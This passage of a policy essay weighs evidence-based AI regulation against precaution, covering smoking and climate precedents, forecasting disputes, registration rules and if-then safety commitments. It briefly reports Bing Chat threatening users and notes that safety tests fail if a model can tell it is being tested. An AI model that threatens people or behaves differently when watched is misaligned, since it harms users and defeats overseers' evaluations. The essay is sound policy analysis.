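The dilemma became a political dispute in California in 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models. He wrote that the state's approach must rest on empirical evidence and science. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) respond that too high a standard of proof can make evidence harder to get. They note that companies demanded proof to delay action on tobacco and fossil fuels. They quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who came to regret his part in the industry's campaign: "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay." They also put congressional testimony on smoking from 1965 and a 1990 paper against climate action next to a 2024 letter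 opposing the California bill, and ask readers to guess which is which.

Bommasani and colleagues recount that studies in the 1950s linked smoking to lung cancer, and that tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm while the companies publicly stressed uncertainty. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a mild one-line warning on the packet. They also report that ExxonMobil's scientists modelled global warming with an accuracy of 63–83% while the company publicly called such projections speculative.

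These cases are a good reason to ask who benefits from a call for more evidence. They give weaker support for acting on the possibility of an intelligence explosion, because the tobacco and oil companies already had strong evidence and misled the public about it. Nobody is known to be hiding proof that an explosion is coming. Casper and colleagues also chose disputes where the warnings proved right, and a fair test would include false alarms. The closest parallel is the records AI companies keep private, such as the evidence Anthropic removed from METR's published assessment of its research.

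Casper and colleagues explain more convincingly why evidence does not arrive by itself. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and the company never published an account of the decisions that led to this. Lawyers advise companies not to put known hazards in writing, because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court. A government that waits for such evidence may never get it unless it requires somebody to produce it.

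"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" separates substantive rules, which cover what developers may do, from process rules, which cover how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a nutrition label is a process rule. The paper accepts that poor evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a ban, but argues that it is a reason to require the label sooner. Its fifteen proposals include registering advanced models with the government, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By its count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the fifteen and the United Kingdom one.

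One argument for registration rules is that the cost of unnecessary paperwork is "practically negligible" next to the risks of AI. But a registration form removes only a small part of those risks, so its cost should be compared with that part. The better argument is that the information collected would improve every later decision, including a decision to do nothing more.

### The case against acting on guesses

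Narayanan and Kapoor reject the use of such probabilities in policy, at least for human extinction. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they consider how a forecaster could justify a figure to a sceptic. Car insurers use the record of similar cases, but extinction by AI has no reference class. Astronomers can derive the probability of a large asteroid impact from theory, because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to extrapolate to large ones, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI.

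That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median AI expert put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said at least 12%, and another quarter said 0.25% or less.

A good forecasting record on other questions would not show whom to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a figure below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, each would need to make about a hundred million forecasts before the more accurate one had a 95% chance of scoring better. Someone who reports one-in-a-million risks as 1% risks can therefore look like an excellent forecaster.

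They also argue that a government owes an explanation to the people it restricts. A state that forbids companies to release their models openly deprives everyone who would have used them, and it cannot justify this with a hunch. *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* makes a similar complaint about predictions that AGI is near, finding that they rely on narrative arguments and improvised models where evidence-based policy would require much more.

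The law professor Matthew Tokson replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024). He points out that governments already regulate risks from pandemics, climate change and genetic modification without exact probabilities. Where a new technology carries a real risk of catastrophe, he recommends the maximin rule of choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. He adds that people can use precedents to estimate the parts of the risk, such as AI systems that already outperform people in narrow fields, systems that have pursued the wrong goal, and species that died out after more capable ones arrived.

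Tokson is right that uncertainty alone does not rule out regulation, but maximin still requires probabilities, because he applies it only to "nontrivial" risks and someone has to judge which risks those are. Maximin also gives no clear answer if regulation has a terrible worst case of its own. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that drastic measures to control superintelligence would make matters much worse.

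Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism of the risk estimates most weakens the case for expensive measures. Estimates that run from nearly zero to 12% cannot justify a ban that breaks even at 30%. They give more support to a measure that breaks even at 0.2%, because both medians from the tournament are above that figure. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that even the superforecasters may be vastly overestimating the risk, which would cast doubt on that measure too.

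The Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published in May 2026, argues for relying on demonstrated harm. It accepts that precaution is sometimes warranted, but says precaution needs a stronger justification because the predicted harm may never happen, or may happen differently. It adds that restrictions on AI companies burden people who have done nothing wrong, when governments could instead make society better able to withstand misuse. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, would go further and keep the existing rules until researchers understand the marginal risk, meaning the risk that AI adds to that of existing computer systems.

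When a rule is based on demonstrated harm, legislators know what the harm looks like and who causes it, and they can check whether the rule has reduced it. This works for fraud with cloned voices, where there are many cases to learn from, but it works badly for a catastrophe that might happen only once. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew safely nine times before it was lost on its tenth flight in 1986. Those nine flights could not rule out a disaster, just as a few dozen harmless test runs cannot rule out rare misbehaviour by an AI model.

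### Measures that produce evidence

The two sides are much closer on measures that produce information. After his veto, Newsom commissioned the California report, which came out in June 2025. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that developers disclose more about their safety practices and testing, that the law protect outside testers and whistleblowers, and that the state collect reports of harmful incidents. They count simulations and historical comparisons as evidence, along with observed harms.

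Casper and colleagues had earlier criticised an article by seventeen researchers that asked for strong evidence before any far-reaching policy, partly because five of the researchers had company ties that the article did not name. Two of the five, Fei-Fei Li and Percy Liang, later helped to lead or advise the California report, which recommends much of what Casper and colleagues want. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and they treat reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in itself.

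Companies can also commit in advance to a response if a test gives a certain result. Such "if-then" commitments suit people who disagree about the future, because a sceptic who expects the condition never to be met loses little by agreeing to the response. In February 2025 Anthropic said there was a substantial probability that its next model would need stricter safeguards against helping people make weapons. In May it released Claude Opus 4 with additional safeguards because it could not rule out that they were necessary. This standard requires far less evidence than showing that the model was dangerous without them.

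According to Bengio and colleagues, twelve companies published or updated plans of this general kind in 2025. The European Union has produced a code of practice for general-purpose AI, China a second version of its safety governance framework, and the G7 countries a common format for company reports. Most of these measures are voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to make some of them law. The companies' plans differ in the risks they cover, the thresholds they set and what happens when a model reaches one. There is little evidence yet of how much such measures reduce harm. Tests are a weak trigger if a model can tell it is being tested, and a company that judges its own results has an interest in finding that its model has not reached the threshold.

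A commitment to respond to an intelligence explosion could take effect when AI progress reaches a set speed. A company might agree to admit outside inspectors and hold back its next training run if its models began to improve four times as fast as they did before AI took part in the research. METR's estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic would not yet meet that condition, but it shows that people can at least try to measure the speedup. The threshold has to be low enough to leave time for the response. If inspectors need a year to hire staff and learn how a company works, six months' warning is too short.

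*Radical Optionality* argues that governments should build up expertise now because the institutions they would need take years to create. The argument assumes a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years, which is easier to support than an intelligence explosion. Expert staff would also be useful if AI advanced slowly, so the value of hiring them does not depend entirely on the forecast.

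### The forecast behind doing nothing

Early advocates of work on AI safety argued that people who do nothing are also relying on a forecast. They compared the question with global warming. Standard physics implies that carbon dioxide traps heat, so a government that waits for stronger proof is betting against the physics. Similarly, a government that ignores the possibility of an intelligence explosion is assuming that one will not happen soon, that it will be harmless, or that nothing useful can be done about it.

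This is a fair answer to anyone who treats inaction as neutral, and it applies to Narayanan and Kapoor too. They wrote that restricting AI development would be unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader asked how they could be so confident of this if nobody can forecast that risk reliably. Their objection to other people's estimates also applies to their own prediction.

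The argument does not show that forecasts of global warming and of an intelligence explosion are equally well supported. Physicists had tested the heat-trapping effect of carbon dioxide, whereas the claim that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate still depends on a bridging assumption. Someone may also reject a precaution without believing that no explosion will happen, because they think the probability is below the break-even point or that the measure would not work. Ignoring a warning about an alien invasion also involves a forecast, so advocates of precautions still have to give reasons for the probability they assign to an explosion.

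Waiting can be sensible if better evidence will arrive in time to act on it. Someone who recommends waiting should therefore estimate how much warning there would be and how long a response would take.
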